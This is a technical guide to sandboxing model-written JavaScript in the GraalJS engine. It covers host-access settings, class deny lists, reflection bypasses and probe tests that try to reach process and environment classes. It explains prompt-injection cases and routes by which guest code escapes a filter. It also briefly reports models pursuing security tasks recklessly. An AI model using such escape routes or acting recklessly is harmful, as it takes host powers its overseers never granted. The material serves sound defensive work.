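# Sandboxing model-written code in an embedded JavaScript engine: denied host access, blocked classes and statement limits

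## What an embedded JavaScript engine does and what its sandbox must withstand

A JavaScript engine is a program that reads JavaScript source text and executes it. Every web browser contains one. Developers can also embed an engine in another application, which means adding it as a library so that the application can run scripts. Applications have long used embedded engines to let customers write formulas, plug-ins or business rules without rebuilding the product. A newer use is to run code that a language model has just written. A sandbox is the set of restrictions the application places on such code so that a faulty or hostile script can do only what the developer meant to allow.

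The host is the application that embeds the engine, and guest code is the JavaScript the engine runs for it. The embedder is the developer who configures the engine and decides what guest code may do. GraalJS, the main case here, is the GraalVM project's JavaScript engine. Its hosts are Java programs, which run on the Java virtual machine (JVM), the runtime that executes compiled Java. According to GraalVM's *GraalJS* documentation, the engine follows ECMAScript, the standard that defines JavaScript, and works on ordinary Java distributions such as OpenJDK as well as on GraalVM's own.

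Five lines of Java are enough to take a script from text to result:

```java
try (Context context = Context.create("js")) {
    String script = "celsius => celsius * 9 / 5 + 32";
    Value convert = context.eval("js", script);
    System.out.println(convert.execute(100).asInt());   // prints 212
}
```

This code follows the introductory example in GraalVM's *Embedding Languages*. The first line creates a context, an execution environment for guest code with its own global variables, privileges and limits. The second stores the script as a string, which in an agent would come from the model. `eval` parses and runs the script, producing a JavaScript function that Java accesses through a `Value` object. The host then calls the function with the argument 100 and converts the result to a Java integer. The context closes when the `try` block ends.

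GraalVM also uses the term "engine" for the object beneath the context. This object holds parsed and compiled code and can serve many contexts, so a host can give each run a fresh context without compiling the same script again.

In the example, host and guest code share one operating-system process, including its memory, processor time, open files and any credentials the host has loaded. Guest code can also use the host's Java code through host interop, which lets a script look up Java classes and use Java objects. A default context restricts this. According to GraalVM, if the embedder enables all access, guest code can use any resource that the host's own Java code can use.

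### Why agents write programs

An agent is a language model that an application runs in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, the application carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to generate its next request. Usually each request is a tool call, a structured message that names one function and its arguments.

When a model calls tools directly, every result passes through it, which is wasteful when one call feeds the next. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, describes an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a record in Salesforce, a customer database. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.) The model reads the transcript and then writes it out again for the second call. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000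 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A program can instead keep the transcript in a variable and return only a line of confirmation. Tool descriptions also use tokens, and in Anthropic's example, loading only the descriptions the agent needed reduced the total from 150,000 to 2,000. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* also conjectures that models have seen an enormous amount of real TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, in training but only a small set of contrived tool calls.

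*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared single tool calls with short Python programs across 14 models, on 309 tasks from a standard function-calling benchmark. Programs matched or beat single calls in 11 models. In the other three, all from OpenAI, accuracy was 20 to 27 percentage points lower with programs, because those models wrote line breaks in a form that made multi-line scripts fail. The advantage of programs grew with the size of the job, reaching 18.8 points on chains of twelve or more dependent calls. When a task needed 100 independent calls, Claude Sonnet 5 always issued the full set from a program but never as single calls. The test functions only echoed their arguments, so the experiment measured whether models wrote the right calls, not whether they would finish real work.

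A study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University used tasks closer to real work, and its results were less favourable to restricted programs. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models simulated office tasks through a full command shell, through single tool calls, and through programs restricted to a fixed catalogue of functions. On a benchmark that imitates a software company, Opus 4.8 scored 69.4% with the shell, 52.9% with restricted programs and 44.9% with single calls. GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% with the shell and about 45% with either of the others. On a second benchmark, of banking, consulting and legal work, restricted programs did slightly worse than single calls. Restricted programs used fewer tokens than single calls throughout, and less than half as many for Opus 4.8 on the first benchmark.

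An embedder who confines a model to a few approved functions should therefore expect lower cost than with single calls, but not necessarily better results. In this study, confined models scored 7 to 22 points lower than models with a full shell. Mak and colleagues accordingly recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate arbitrary code, and restricted programs where security or compliance rules require an approved catalogue.

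### Starting from nothing or from a whole computer

A shell needs a computer to run on. For agents this is often a container, a packaged environment with its own file system and processes, which shares the operating-system kernel of the machine beneath it. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers both a container and an embedded interpreter, and the post that explains the choice gives a useful vocabulary. Lovell (2026), in *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox*, separates two requirements. Execution isolation means that agent-written code cannot compromise the host it runs on. Capability isolation means that the agent can touch only the data and actions that the developer deliberately handed to it. (The "sandbox" of the title is the container; the interpreter is a sandbox too in the wider sense used here.)

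The two products isolate capabilities in opposite ways. A container starts with a file system, installed packages and a shell, and the developer removes capabilities until the remainder seems acceptable. The agent keeps any that the developer forgets to remove. An interpreter starts with only the language itself, meaning variables, functions, loops and conditions. It cannot open a file or make a network request until the host supplies a function that does so, and if the developer forgets to supply one, the agent has too little access rather than too much. LangChain's interpreter, for example, can start subordinate agents only through a function whose limits the host sets, including how many agents may run at once.

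Cloudflare's *Code Mode* post on its own API describes a similar design, in which model-written code runs in a lightweight environment with no file system, no environment variables and outside requests turned off by default. The host can also keep secrets such as credentials from the generated code by giving it a function that makes authenticated requests, as Cloudflare's documentation describes.

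Either kind of isolation can fail while the other holds. A well-sealed container protects the machine, but if it holds a database password and an open network connection, a script inside it can still send out customer records. An interpreter that exposes only one harmless function has almost no capabilities to misuse, yet a flaw in the engine could give a script control of the whole process. LangChain guards against such a flaw by running a small engine, QuickJS, inside WebAssembly, a binary format whose code has separate memory. GraalJS in its ordinary configuration has no such separation of memory. Guest objects live in the same Java heap as the host's, and keeping them apart depends on the correctness of the engine, the embedder's settings and every function the embedder adds.

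### Four sources of harm

Guest code does damage by violating one or more of three properties: confidentiality, meaning that information reaches only those entitled to it; integrity, meaning that data and systems change only as authorised; and availability, meaning that the service keeps running. Four sources of harm threaten these properties, each harder to contain than the one before.

A plain bug is the easiest problem to contain. A model may write a loop whose exit condition never comes true, a function that calls itself without end, or a list that grows until memory runs out. These bugs threaten availability, including the host's if the script shares its process. An endless loop occupies a thread and a processor core, and exhausted memory can bring down every other task in the same JVM. The host can stop the script at a cap on statements, seconds or bytes without determining what the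 script was for.

Well-meant code can stay within every resource limit and still read or send too much. A script meant to summarise one project folder might read the whole home directory. A leftover debugging line might print an access key into a log, or a web address passed as a parameter might point to a server inside the company network. The main risk is to confidentiality, but integrity is also at risk if the script can write. Such a script may run correctly and finish in milliseconds, so the embedder has to decide in advance which files, network addresses and classes it can reach.

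Prompt injection, in which material that an agent processes alters what the agent does, adds an adversary. Anthropic gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which the agent then follows. The resulting script can serve someone else's ends while calling only functions that the embedder approved. Lovell imagines a wedding-planning agent that reads contracts and guests' replies, emails vendors and approves deposits. One hostile reply from a guest could lead it to read the private budget and confirm changes that the couple never made. This threatens both confidentiality and integrity, but checking each call separately would not catch it, because reading the budget and writing to vendors are both part of the agent's job.

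The embedder can control which powers an agent combines. Lovell cites Meta's "rule of two", which says that until prompt injection is solved, an agent should have at most two of these powers: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An interpreter that starts with no host functions makes the rule practical, since the embedder can leave out the function that sends messages. This makes the agent less useful, because a wedding-planning agent that cannot write to vendors can do only part of its job.

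Code written to break out is the hardest to contain. It is meant to escape, which means gaining host powers that the embedder did not grant. It may exploit a flaw in the engine, or use one Java object to reach a more powerful one. An escape threatens the confidentiality, integrity and availability of everything the host process can access. It also undoes the defences against the other three harms, because the caps, the class restrictions and the checks inside each function all run in the process that the attacker now controls. Such code may come from a stranger who submits a tool, or from a model influenced by injected text. The threat can also arise without an attacker. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly during security tests.

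GraalVM's preset restrictions, called sandbox policies, follow a similar scale of trust. The CONSTRAINED policy is for trusted code whose access to the host needs regulating. For trusted code that may misbehave because of bugs or untrusted input, GraalVM recommends the stricter ISOLATED policy, which separates host and guest more deeply. Most model-written code fits that second description, even when nobody means harm. By GraalVM's standard, careful settings in a shared heap are therefore modest protection for an agent.

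### Spring AI Playground

Spring AI Playground, an open-source desktop application for building tools that agents can call, uses that modest level and documents it in detail. The application is written in Java with the Spring Boot framework. Its *AI Agent Tool Safety Architecture* describes how it runs user-written JavaScript inside its own JVM with the GraalJS engine. Its *Tool Studio* guide defines a tool as a short JavaScript action with a specification that contains a name, a description, parameters, optional fixed values and sandbox settings. The application comes with 86 tools.

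One of these, `getWeather`, is the example in Spring AI Playground's *Author and Validate a Tool*. The tool's author reads the code and the description that a model uses to decide when to call the tool, then enters a sample location such as Seoul. Clicking "Test & Publish" runs the script in the sandbox with that sample. If the run succeeds, the tool receives what the project calls a Local Pass, and the application immediately adds it to a built-in MCP server on the same machine. A tool that fails stays a draft that no agent can see. The pass is evidence that the tool works for the sample input under its declared permissions, but not that it can safely handle malicious input.

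Once `getWeather` is published, a model in the application's chat window or an outside program such as Claude Desktop or Cursor can call it. The model sends the tool's name and a location. The server passes the call to an executor, which determines the policy for that call, sets up a GraalJS context with the permitted functions and runs the script. The script fetches the weather through one of those functions, and the script's result is returned to the model over MCP.

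In this arrangement the agent supplies only the arguments to code that has already been tested, so a person can inspect a Playground tool before any agent uses it. LangChain's interpreter, by contrast, receives a new program whenever the model writes one. Injected text can still influence which Playground tool the model calls and with what arguments. The application asks a human to approve sensitive calls, according to the project's README, which Glama's *Spring AI Playground* page reproduces.

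The project's documentation distinguishes safety from security. The sandbox handles safety, which means keeping a small script from doing what its author did not intend, such as running forever, reading the wrong file or leaking a secret into a log. Security means controlling who may contact the MCP server. A separate component, Spring Security, handles this, and Spring AI Playground leaves it off by default for a single user on a local machine.

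This distinction covers the four sources of harm unevenly. Bugs and well-meant overreach are safety problems in the project's sense, and the sandbox addresses both. Prompt injection fits neither category well, since the harmful request can come from an authorised agent calling a tool whose author meant no harm. Checking who calls the server also doesn't help against a tool whose author wrote it to escape the sandbox. In the README that Glama reproduces, the maintainers describe the in-process sandbox as "not adversarial-grade isolation" and tell users to run untrusted tool code inside a container or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

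## Creating a context that can reach nothing on the host

The default settings of a GraalJS context provide much of a sandbox by denying guest code access to Java classes, files, processes and environment variables. Guest code gains such access only if the embedder grants it through `Context.Builder`, the Java object that configures and creates the context. The table lists the relevant privileges from GraalVM's *Class Context.Builder*.

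| Privilege | Builder method | Default | What a grant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class lookup | `allowHostClassLookup` | No classes | Java classes by name, through `Java.type` |
| Member access | `allowHostAccess` | `HostAccess.EXPLICIT` | Methods, constructors and fields of Java classes and objects |
| Class loading | `allowHostClassLoading` | Off | New Java classes from JAR or class files |
| Files and sockets | `allowIO` | `IOAccess.NONE` | The host's files and network connections, or a substitute file system |
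| Processes | `allowCreateProcess` | Off | Other programs on the machine |
| Threads | `allowCreateThread` | Off | New threads, which end when the context closes |
| Native access | `allowNativeAccess` | Off | The native interface, which leads to machine code outside the JVM's checks |
| Environment variables | `allowEnvironmentAccess` | `EnvironmentAccess.NONE` | The host's variables, which often include access keys |
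| Other languages | `allowPolyglotAccess` | `PolyglotAccess.NONE` | Code and values in other installed guest languages, such as Python |
| Inner contexts | `allowInnerContextOptions` | Off | Contexts inside this one, with different option values |

These settings depend on one another. `allowIO` and `allowCreateProcess` restrict what a script can do through its own language's functions. The JavaScript standard defines no way to open a file, start a program or read an environment variable, but GraalJS adds a handful of functions, such as `load`, which according to Oracle's *JavaScript Compatibility* runs source code from a file path or web address.

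Java has classes that do all these things, and the context's settings don't apply to them. A script that can look up Java's process-launching class and call its public methods can start a program even under `allowCreateProcess(false)`. GraalVM's *Sandboxing* describes the same problem with files, where a host method that writes to arbitrary files bypasses the ban on file access. How well the other settings protect the host therefore depends on class lookup and member access.

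Some grants also allow less than their names suggest. Permission to load classes is useful only with file access, class lookup and a suitable host access policy. Permission to create threads adds little, because GraalJS does not let two threads use one context at the same time. According to GraalVM's *Migration Guide from Nashorn to GraalJS*, a script can start only threads whose task is Java code.

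Some defaults are too permissive for a sandbox. A script prints to the host's standard output unless the embedder supplies other streams, so its lines can be mistaken for the host's log messages. The context has no resource limits. Its host access policy is EXPLICIT, which exposes any member that a Java developer has marked for export. GraalVM also allows value sharing by default, so the host can pass an object to another context while it stays tied to its original one. If a host runs scripts for several users, turning off value sharing means that accidentally passing an object between contexts fails with an error.

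A context that closes these gaps, apart from the missing resource limits, needs only a few lines:

```java
Context context = Context.newBuilder("js")
        .allowHostAccess(HostAccess.NONE)
        .allowValueSharing(false)
        .in(InputStream.nullInputStream())
        .out(output)
        .err(errors)
        .build();
```

`output` and `errors` are streams the host creates to collect what the script prints. The argument `"js"` confines the context to JavaScript even if the host has other languages installed. Any privilege the code doesn't set keeps its default from the table.

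### Two gates between a script and a Java class

Most embedders eventually want to share something with the script, and host interop limits this access with two separate checks. The class filter controls which Java classes guest code can look up by name, and the host access policy controls which members of a class or object it can use.

GraalJS provides `Java.type` only if the embedder supplies a class filter, a piece of the embedder's own Java code that receives the full name of each class a script looks up. If the filter returns false, the script gets an ordinary JavaScript error, which it can catch and ignore, so an embedder who wants to know about refused lookups should log them inside the filter. According to GraalVM, allowing class lookup also creates a global variable, `java`, so existing code can refer to `java.io.File` directly. A text search for `Java.type` would miss such code.

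A small Java class shows how the two checks combine. It has one method that the embedder has marked for guest code and one that the embedder has not:

```java
package app;

public class Rates {
    @HostAccess.Export
    public static double euroToDollar() { return 1.25; }

    public static String apiKey() { return "example-key"; }
}
```

The script tries to use both:

```javascript
const Rates = Java.type('app.Rates');
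print(Rates.euroToDollar());
print(Rates.apiKey());
```

| Class filter | Host access policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | EXPLICIT | The first line throws a ReferenceError, because `Java` does not exist |
| Accepts only `app.Clock` | EXPLICIT | The first line throws a TypeError about access to `app.Rates` |
| Accepts `app.Rates` | EXPLICIT | The script prints 1.25, then throws a TypeError at `apiKey()` |
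| Accepts `app.Rates` | ALL | The script prints 1.25 and the key |

When a filter rejects `app.Rates`, the error reads "Access to host class app.Rates is not allowed or does not exist", following the wording in GraalVM's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A misspelt name produces the same message, so a script cannot use it to find out which libraries the host contains. The ambiguity also makes it harder for a developer to fix a broken tool.

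The class filter and the host access policy are independent checks. If the embedder sets the policy to ALL but supplies no filter, the script still stops at its first line because `Java` does not exist. If the filter accepts `app.Rates` but the policy is NONE, `Java.type` returns the class, but the call to `euroToDollar()` fails. The policy also applies to objects the host passes to the script directly, which bypass the class filter. An embedder who rejects every class name but passes in a Java object under ALL still exposes all of that object's public members.

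### What the four general policies permit

A host access policy is a set of permissions that the embedder assembles with a builder. GraalVM's *Class HostAccess* lists the builder calls that would reproduce each predefined policy, so the policies are easy to compare.

| Policy | Builder calls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| NONE | None | Guest code can hold Java objects but not use their members |
| EXPLICIT | `allowAccessAnnotatedBy(Export)`, `allowImplementationsAnnotatedBy(Implementable)`, `allowImplementationsAnnotatedBy(FunctionalInterface)` | Guest code can use public members marked `@HostAccess.Export` and implement certain Java interfaces |
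| SCOPED | The same, with `methodScoping(true)` and `disableMethodScopingAnnotatedBy(DisableMethodScoping)` | As EXPLICIT, but objects that guest code passes to a host method expire when the method returns |
| ALL | `allowPublicAccess(true)`, `allowAccessInheritance(true)`, `allowAllImplementations(true)`, `allowAllClassImplementations(true)`, and access to arrays, lists, buffers, iterables, iterators and maps | Guest code can use every public member of public classes |

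EXPLICIT lets host and guest code call each other. A script can call an exported Java method, and it can also pass a JavaScript function to Java code that expects an interface with a single method. The host then runs untrusted guest code whenever it calls that method, perhaps at a point where the host's developer did not expect it.

The policy is also stricter than many Java developers expect, because it includes none of ALL's permissions for collections. If the host passes a `java.util.List` into a default context, the script cannot read its elements. Switching to ALL would fix this, but it would expose every public method as well. The embedder can add the single missing permission instead:

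```java
HostAccess policy = HostAccess.newBuilder(HostAccess.EXPLICIT)
        .allowListAccess(true)
        .build();
```

Letting guest code read even a Java list is risky, because the list can have any implementation and reading an element may run host code that was not written with guest code in mind. GraalVM's strictest preset therefore forbids guest access to host lists, maps and similar objects.

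SCOPED limits how long the host can use objects it receives from a script. If a script passes a large object to an exported logging method, EXPLICIT lets the host store the object in a field and keep using it after the call. Under SCOPED, the object becomes invalid when the method returns, unless the embedder has exempted that method with an annotation. According to GraalVM, scoping prevents host and guest objects from forming reference cycles. A host method that only reads its arguments works the same way under either policy, so SCOPED restricts little unless the host needs to keep callbacks.

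A sandbox should not use ALL. GraalVM warns that it gives unrestricted access to reflection, which lets Java code find and use classes and methods at run time. A script can use reflection to reach classes that the class filter doesn't accept, so the filter is not a reliable boundary under ALL. Three more policies, CONSTRAINED, ISOLATED and UNTRUSTED, go with the sandbox policies of the same names.

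### How allowAllAccess(true) widens over time

`allowAllAccess(true)` changes the default for nearly every privilege from denied to granted. The embedder can still switch off individual privileges, before or after this call. This makes it tempting to grant everything and then remove whatever looks dangerous, much as with the container in Lovell's comparison.

A configuration that sets `allowAllAccess(true)` and then switches off individual privileges can become less safe without anyone editing it. According to GraalVM, privileges added to the interface in future will default to full access under `allowAllAccess(true)`. For example, an embedder using version 19.0 might have switched off every privilege that existed then. After an upgrade to version 19.1, the same code would have granted the new privileges for external processes and environment variables, and after an upgrade to version 22.3,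 it would also have granted the one for inner contexts.

A configuration that starts by denying all access mostly avoids this problem, but a change in defaults can still allow something that used to fail. Before version 21.3, passing a guest value from one context to another failed. Version 21.3 made it work by default, regardless of the `allowAllAccess` setting. An embedder who relied on the failure to keep users' data apart would have had to learn of the change and call `allowValueSharing(false)`.

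Tools that check source code without running it can catch the worst case. PVS-Studio's *V5339. OWASP. Potential RCE vulnerability* (January 2026) flags code that runs an unchecked script in a context with `allowAllAccess(true)`, since the script could execute any command on the machine. It recommends using `allowAllAccess(false)` with the EXPLICIT policy and a class filter instead.

The recommendation is sound, but the sample filter is slightly too broad. It accepts any name that starts with `com.example.api`, including names in an unrelated package such as `com.example.apitools`. Comparing full class names avoids this. To allow a whole package, the embedder should end the prefix with a dot.

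### ScriptEngine and Nashorn compatibility

Older Java applications often run scripts through `ScriptEngine`, a general scripting interface in Java's standard library. For years the JavaScript engine behind it was Nashorn, which came with the Java Development Kit (JDK) through version 14. GraalJS can replace Nashorn behind the same interface. An embedder who inherits such an application has to recheck the defaults, because Nashorn gave scripts access to Java classes unless other security settings prevented it.

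An ordinary GraalJS `ScriptEngine` denies scripts access to the host, class lookup, files, threads and native code by default. GraalVM's current *ScriptEngine Implementation* page lists the options for these kinds of access, and all of them default to false unless the application started in Nashorn compatibility mode. GraalVM's current *Security Guide* appears to contradict this, saying that the Nashorn-compatible `ScriptEngine` interface "will create a context with all privileges granted to the script". But according to the GraalVM migration guide, compatibility mode turns on the relevant access options for scripts that run through `ScriptEngine`, though not for those that run in a `Context`. The warning in the *Security Guide* therefore fits `ScriptEngine` in compatibility mode.

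A single flag on the Java command line, `polyglot.js.nashorn-compat=true`, enables Nashorn compatibility mode. According to GraalVM, such properties apply to every `ScriptEngine` in the JVM. Adding the flag to keep an old report script working can therefore also give host access to the engine that runs a model's code in the same application. The flag sits in a launch script or deployment file, so a reviewer who reads only the Java source would not see it.

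Another drawback of `ScriptEngine` for a sandbox is that it always permits experimental options, which GraalVM advises against in production. The embedder must also set access options before the engine creates its context, and even reading a variable can create it. GraalVM keeps the interface for legacy applications and strongly encourages using `Context` instead. A host that cannot drop `ScriptEngine` can construct one from a `Context.Builder`, which makes all the settings in the first table available.

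Compatibility mode is a poor choice for model-written code even in a `Context`. It adds Java package names and functions such as `exit` and `quit` to the global variables. It also defaults to ECMAScript 5, which predates `let` and arrow functions, so much of what a model writes would fail to parse.

### LangChain4j's JavaScript tool

LangChain4j, a Java library for building applications on language models, has a ready-made tool for running JavaScript. LangChain4j's *Class GraalVmJavaScriptExecutionTool* lists a single method, which takes a string of JavaScript and runs it with GraalVM. The model supplies this code with each call, unlike the code of a Spring AI Playground tool. LangChain4j warns that "it might be dangerous to execute the code".

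The tool's documentation does not list its privileges but refers developers to the underlying engine class. LangChain4j's *Class GraalVmPythonExecutionEngine*, which documents the Python engine in the same module, repeats the warning and points to GraalVM's CONSTRAINED sandbox policy and UNTRUSTED host access policy. This suggests that the module's contexts use those two settings, but it does not establish whether the JavaScript engine uses them.

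A script has little access to the host under GraalVM's CONSTRAINED sandbox policy. According to GraalVM's *Enum Class SandboxPolicy*, the policy rules out all-access mode, native access, class loading, external processes and environment variables, and requires the host to redirect the output streams. But the script and the host still share one heap. GraalVM makes resource limits compulsory only in the two stricter presets, so with the CONSTRAINED settings alone, an endless loop would run until something else stopped it.

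The tool's constructor takes no arguments, so a developer cannot use it to add a time limit or change the host access policy. Anyone adopting the tool should read the engine's source for the exact version they install. If an application needs limits, wrapping `Context.Builder` in a small tool is probably easier than working around the missing parameters.

### What plain JavaScript can still do

A script with no privileges can still use the whole JavaScript language. It can transform text and JSON, sort records and do arithmetic, which is the reason for running it, but the same features can also cause trouble.

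A script can use `eval` or the `Function` constructor to build new code from strings while it runs. The new code has no more privileges than the original script, but it doesn't have to appear in the text that the host received. A host that searches scripts for forbidden words before running them can therefore miss those words.

JavaScript's `Date` object also provides fine-grained timing, which guest code can use to time its own execution, according to GraalVM. If the host later provides a function whose speed depends on a secret, a script could time repeated calls to it to learn something about the secret. Under the UNTRUSTED sandbox policy, GraalVM reduces the clock's precision to one second by default. `Date` also reveals the host's time zone unless the embedder sets another with `timeZone`.

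The access settings also cannot stop a script from using too much processor time or memory, because neither requires a privilege. A single built-in operation, such as sorting a huge array, can run for a long time, and so can some regular expressions on quite short inputs. A script can also fill the shared heap.

A script can also return any value. If the host inserts that value into a database query or a web page without checking it, the script can do damage through the host's code even without host access.

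Denying host access also does not protect against flaws in the engine itself. An earlier edition of GraalVM's *Security Guide* stated that contexts denied access to managed resources by default, yet called GraalVM "not suited to be used as a sandbox for running untrusted code" and recommended external isolation for that purpose. The current edition describes support for untrusted code, but only in an appropriately configured context, and the default sandbox policy is TRUSTED.

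### Probes that should all fail

A short test can confirm that the context's settings block access to the host. In the code below, `newGuestContext()` stands for the method the application uses to create contexts for real scripts. The test calls that method because a test of a separate copy of the settings would miss any later change to the real ones.

```java
Path file = Files.writeString(
        Files.createTempFile("probe", ".js"), "42");

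String[] probes = {
    "Java.type('java.lang.String')",
    "Java.type('java.lang.ProcessBuilder')",
    "Java.type('java.lang.Thread')",
    "java.lang.System.getenv('PATH')",
    "load('" + file + "')",
    "Polyglot.export('probe', 42)"
};

for (String probe : probes) {
    try (Context context = newGuestContext()) {
        context.eval("js", probe);
        throw new AssertionError("Not blocked: " + probe);
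    } catch (PolyglotException refused) {
        System.out.println(probe + ": " + refused.getMessage());
    }
}
```

The probes try to look up a harmless class, a class that starts programs and a class that creates threads. They then try to read an environment variable, run a file and write to the store of values that guest languages share. Until the embedder adds a class filter, every probe that uses a Java class fails for the same reason. After that, the separate probes are useful because a mistake in the filter could admit `ProcessBuilder` while still rejecting other names.

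The temporary file contains valid JavaScript because `load` executes what it reads. If the file held plain text, the probe would probably throw an error even in a context with full file access, and the test would pass when it should not. Running the same probes once in a throwaway context with `allowAllAccess(true)` guards against probes that fail for some reason other than denied access, because they should all succeed there.

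Dynamic `import()` needs a separate test because it reports failure through a promise, an object that represents a future result. A refused import doesn't throw an exception that this loop can catch, so the test has to wait for the promise and check that it rejects.

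## Blocking process and reflection classes

An embedder who supplies a class filter must decide which Java class names to reject. A class is dangerous to expose if its public members can do what the context's settings forbid, or if they give access to other classes that the filter has not checked. The twelve entries in Spring AI Playground's default deny list cover both cases.

| Deny entries | What the classes can do |
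|---|---|
| `java.lang.Runtime`, `java.lang.ProcessBuilder`, `java.lang.Process` | Start and control other programs; `Runtime` can also stop the JVM |
| `java.lang.System` | Read environment variables and JVM properties, and stop the JVM |
| `java.lang.Thread`, `java.lang.ThreadGroup` | Start work that continues outside the script's own run, and interrupt other threads |
| `java.lang.Class`, `java.lang.reflect.*` | Find and use classes and their members at run time (reflection) |
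| `java.lang.invoke.*` | Create method handles, which are callable references to methods, constructors and fields |
| `java.lang.ClassLoader` | Turn a name or a block of compiled code into a class |
| `java.util.ServiceLoader`, `java.util.spi.*` | Find and create objects that libraries have registered as extensions |

A script can stop the host with a single call to `Runtime` or `System`. `ClassLoader` and `ServiceLoader` are dangerous indirectly, because of what a script can obtain through them. A service loader, for instance, takes an interface and creates objects of the classes that libraries have registered as implementations of it, so the script never passes the names of those classes to the filter.

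### Why reflection defeats a check by name

Reflection lets Java code examine and use classes through objects that describe them. A `Class` object describes a class, and a `Method` object describes one of its methods. Ordinary Java code names a class in its source, whereas reflective code can take the name from a string at run time. Oracle's *Reflection Use in Native Images* gives a common chain of calls, in which `Class.forName` turns a name into a `Class` object and `getMethod` gets a `Method` object from it. The program can then call the method.

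The class filter runs only on lookups that go through GraalJS. `Class.forName` belongs to Java's own library, so calls to it go to the JVM and bypass the filter. OpenJDK's *JEP 202* (2014), the proposal that added a class filter to Nashorn, concluded that a filter makes no sense while reflection is available, because a script could use `Class.forName` to get around it.

### The deny-first algorithm

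Spring AI Playground combines its deny list with an allow list of five patterns: `java.lang.*`, `java.math.*`, `java.time.*`, `java.util.*` and `java.text.*`. An entry is either an exact class name or a package prefix that ends in `.*`. The matching rules amount to this:

```text
matches(pattern, name):
    if pattern ends with ".*":
        prefix = pattern without the final ".*"
        return name starts with prefix + "."
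    return name equals pattern

isClassAllowed(name):
    if any deny pattern matches name:   return false
    if any allow pattern matches name:  return true
    return false
```

The last line refuses a class that neither list mentions. Five names show the possible outcomes:

| Class name | Deny match | Allow match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `java.math.BigDecimal` | None | `java.math.*` | Accepted |
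| `java.time.format.DateTimeFormatter` | None | `java.time.*` | Accepted |
| `java.io.File` | None | None | Refused |
| `java.lang.Runtime` | `java.lang.Runtime` | `java.lang.*` | Refused |
| `java.lang.reflect.Method` | `java.lang.reflect.*` | `java.lang.*` | Refused |

The allow pattern matches `java.lang.reflect.Method` because its name starts with `java.lang.`, even though it is in a different package from `java.lang`. Only the deny list blocks it. Spring AI Playground documents that patterns match subpackages this way and suggests limiting each pattern to a single package. That would be safer, but it would also block `DateTimeFormatter` until someone added `java.time.format.*`.

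The order of the two checks does not affect the result, because a class passes only if it matches the allow list and does not match the deny list. Ping Identity's login product, AM, which also runs scripts, checks the allow list first and then removes anything on the deny list, according to the company's *Security* documentation.

A pattern for a whole package admits far more than its author probably intended. The filter accepts or refuses whole classes, so a host access policy that exposes public members also exposes every public constructor of an accepted class. Java packages group classes by subject, not by privilege. A class with a harmless main purpose may have one constructor that takes text and another that opens a file or starts background work. Someone who allowed `java.util.*` to get a hash map is unlikely to have read every constructor in that package and its subpackages, and a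 new Java release can add more. Spring AI Playground describes its five patterns as "pure compute", which is too generous for packages this broad.

### Class objects that a script gets without a lookup

Spring AI Playground's maintainers document a gap in its filter, which checks lookups by name but not reflection on a `Class` object that a script obtains in some other way. They call the gap theoretical under the default lists because none of the allowed packages returns arbitrary `Class` objects. They think it matters only for tools that add an unusual class to the allow list.

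This reasoning holds only if the host access policy is strict. Every Java object inherits a public method, `getClass`, which returns the object's `Class`. Denying the name `java.lang.Class` does not block this method, because calling it does not involve looking up a class by name. The host access policy alone determines whether the call works.

The project's documentation does not name its host access policy, but the allow list is a strong clue. Classes in Java's own library are not marked for export, so under the default EXPLICIT policy a script could look up `BigDecimal` but not call it, which would make the allow list nearly useless. So the application presumably either exposes public members in bulk or lists them one by one. The maintainers write that a tighter host access policy would help close the gap, which suggests bulk access. An embedder who copies this design should treat the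 gap as real.

A script that already holds a privileged object can do serious damage, as a flaw in the NetBeans development environment shows. NetBeans 9.0 ran proxy auto-configuration files, small scripts that choose a network proxy for each web address. According to NVD's *CVE-2018-17191*, the Nashorn environment exposed privileged objects that a script could use to get around its execution limits. With any other script engine, NetBeans applied no limits. Either fault allowed remote code execution, and OSV's *CVE-2018-17191* (2018) lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10. A longer list of forbidden class names would probably not have helped, since the script did not need to look the objects up. The general remedy is to keep such objects out of the context or deny access to their members.

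### Closing or widening the gap with the host access policy

`allowPublicAccess(true)`, part of the ALL policy, opens the most host access because it exposes every public member. GraalVM's *Class HostAccess.Builder* discourages both this setting and ALL because they permit unrestricted reflection. An embedder who uses the setting can still block individual classes. `denyAccess(ClassLoader.class)` blocks the members of `ClassLoader` and all its subclasses, while `denyAccess(ClassLoader.class, false)` does not block the subclasses.

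NetBeans' *GraalSDK* uses both forms of denial. Its default policy for GraalVM scripts allows public access, then denies `Class`, `Method`, `Field` and `Proxy` along with their subclasses. It denies `Object` without its subclasses, because every Java class descends from `Object` and denying them all would block everything. Scripts therefore can't call the methods that `Object` itself provides, including `getClass`, but can still use the rest of each object.

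NetBeans calls the result a "very restricted, secure sandbox", although it starts from the setting that GraalVM discourages. The five denials remove the easiest route to reflection, but the policy is still a deny list, and it omits class loaders and method handles. If the host passes in an object with a method that returns a class loader or method handle, the script can use the returned object's public members. `denyAccess` is useful as a second layer over a narrow policy, but weak as a sandbox's main protection.

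A safer policy starts with no access and adds individual members. Suppose a script needs exact decimal arithmetic, which JavaScript's ordinary numbers cannot provide:

```java
Set<String> classes = Set.of("java.math.BigDecimal");

HostAccess members = HostAccess.newBuilder()
        .allowAccess(BigDecimal.class.getConstructor(String.class))
        .allowAccess(BigDecimal.class.getMethod("add", BigDecimal.class))
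        .allowAccess(BigDecimal.class.getMethod("toPlainString"))
        .build();

Context context = Context.newBuilder("js")
        .allowHostClassLookup(classes::contains)
        .allowHostAccess(members)
        .build();
```

The host uses reflection here to pick out one constructor and two methods. The script can create decimals, add them and convert them to text. It cannot call `getClass`, and even if it received a `Class` object, it could not call that object's methods.

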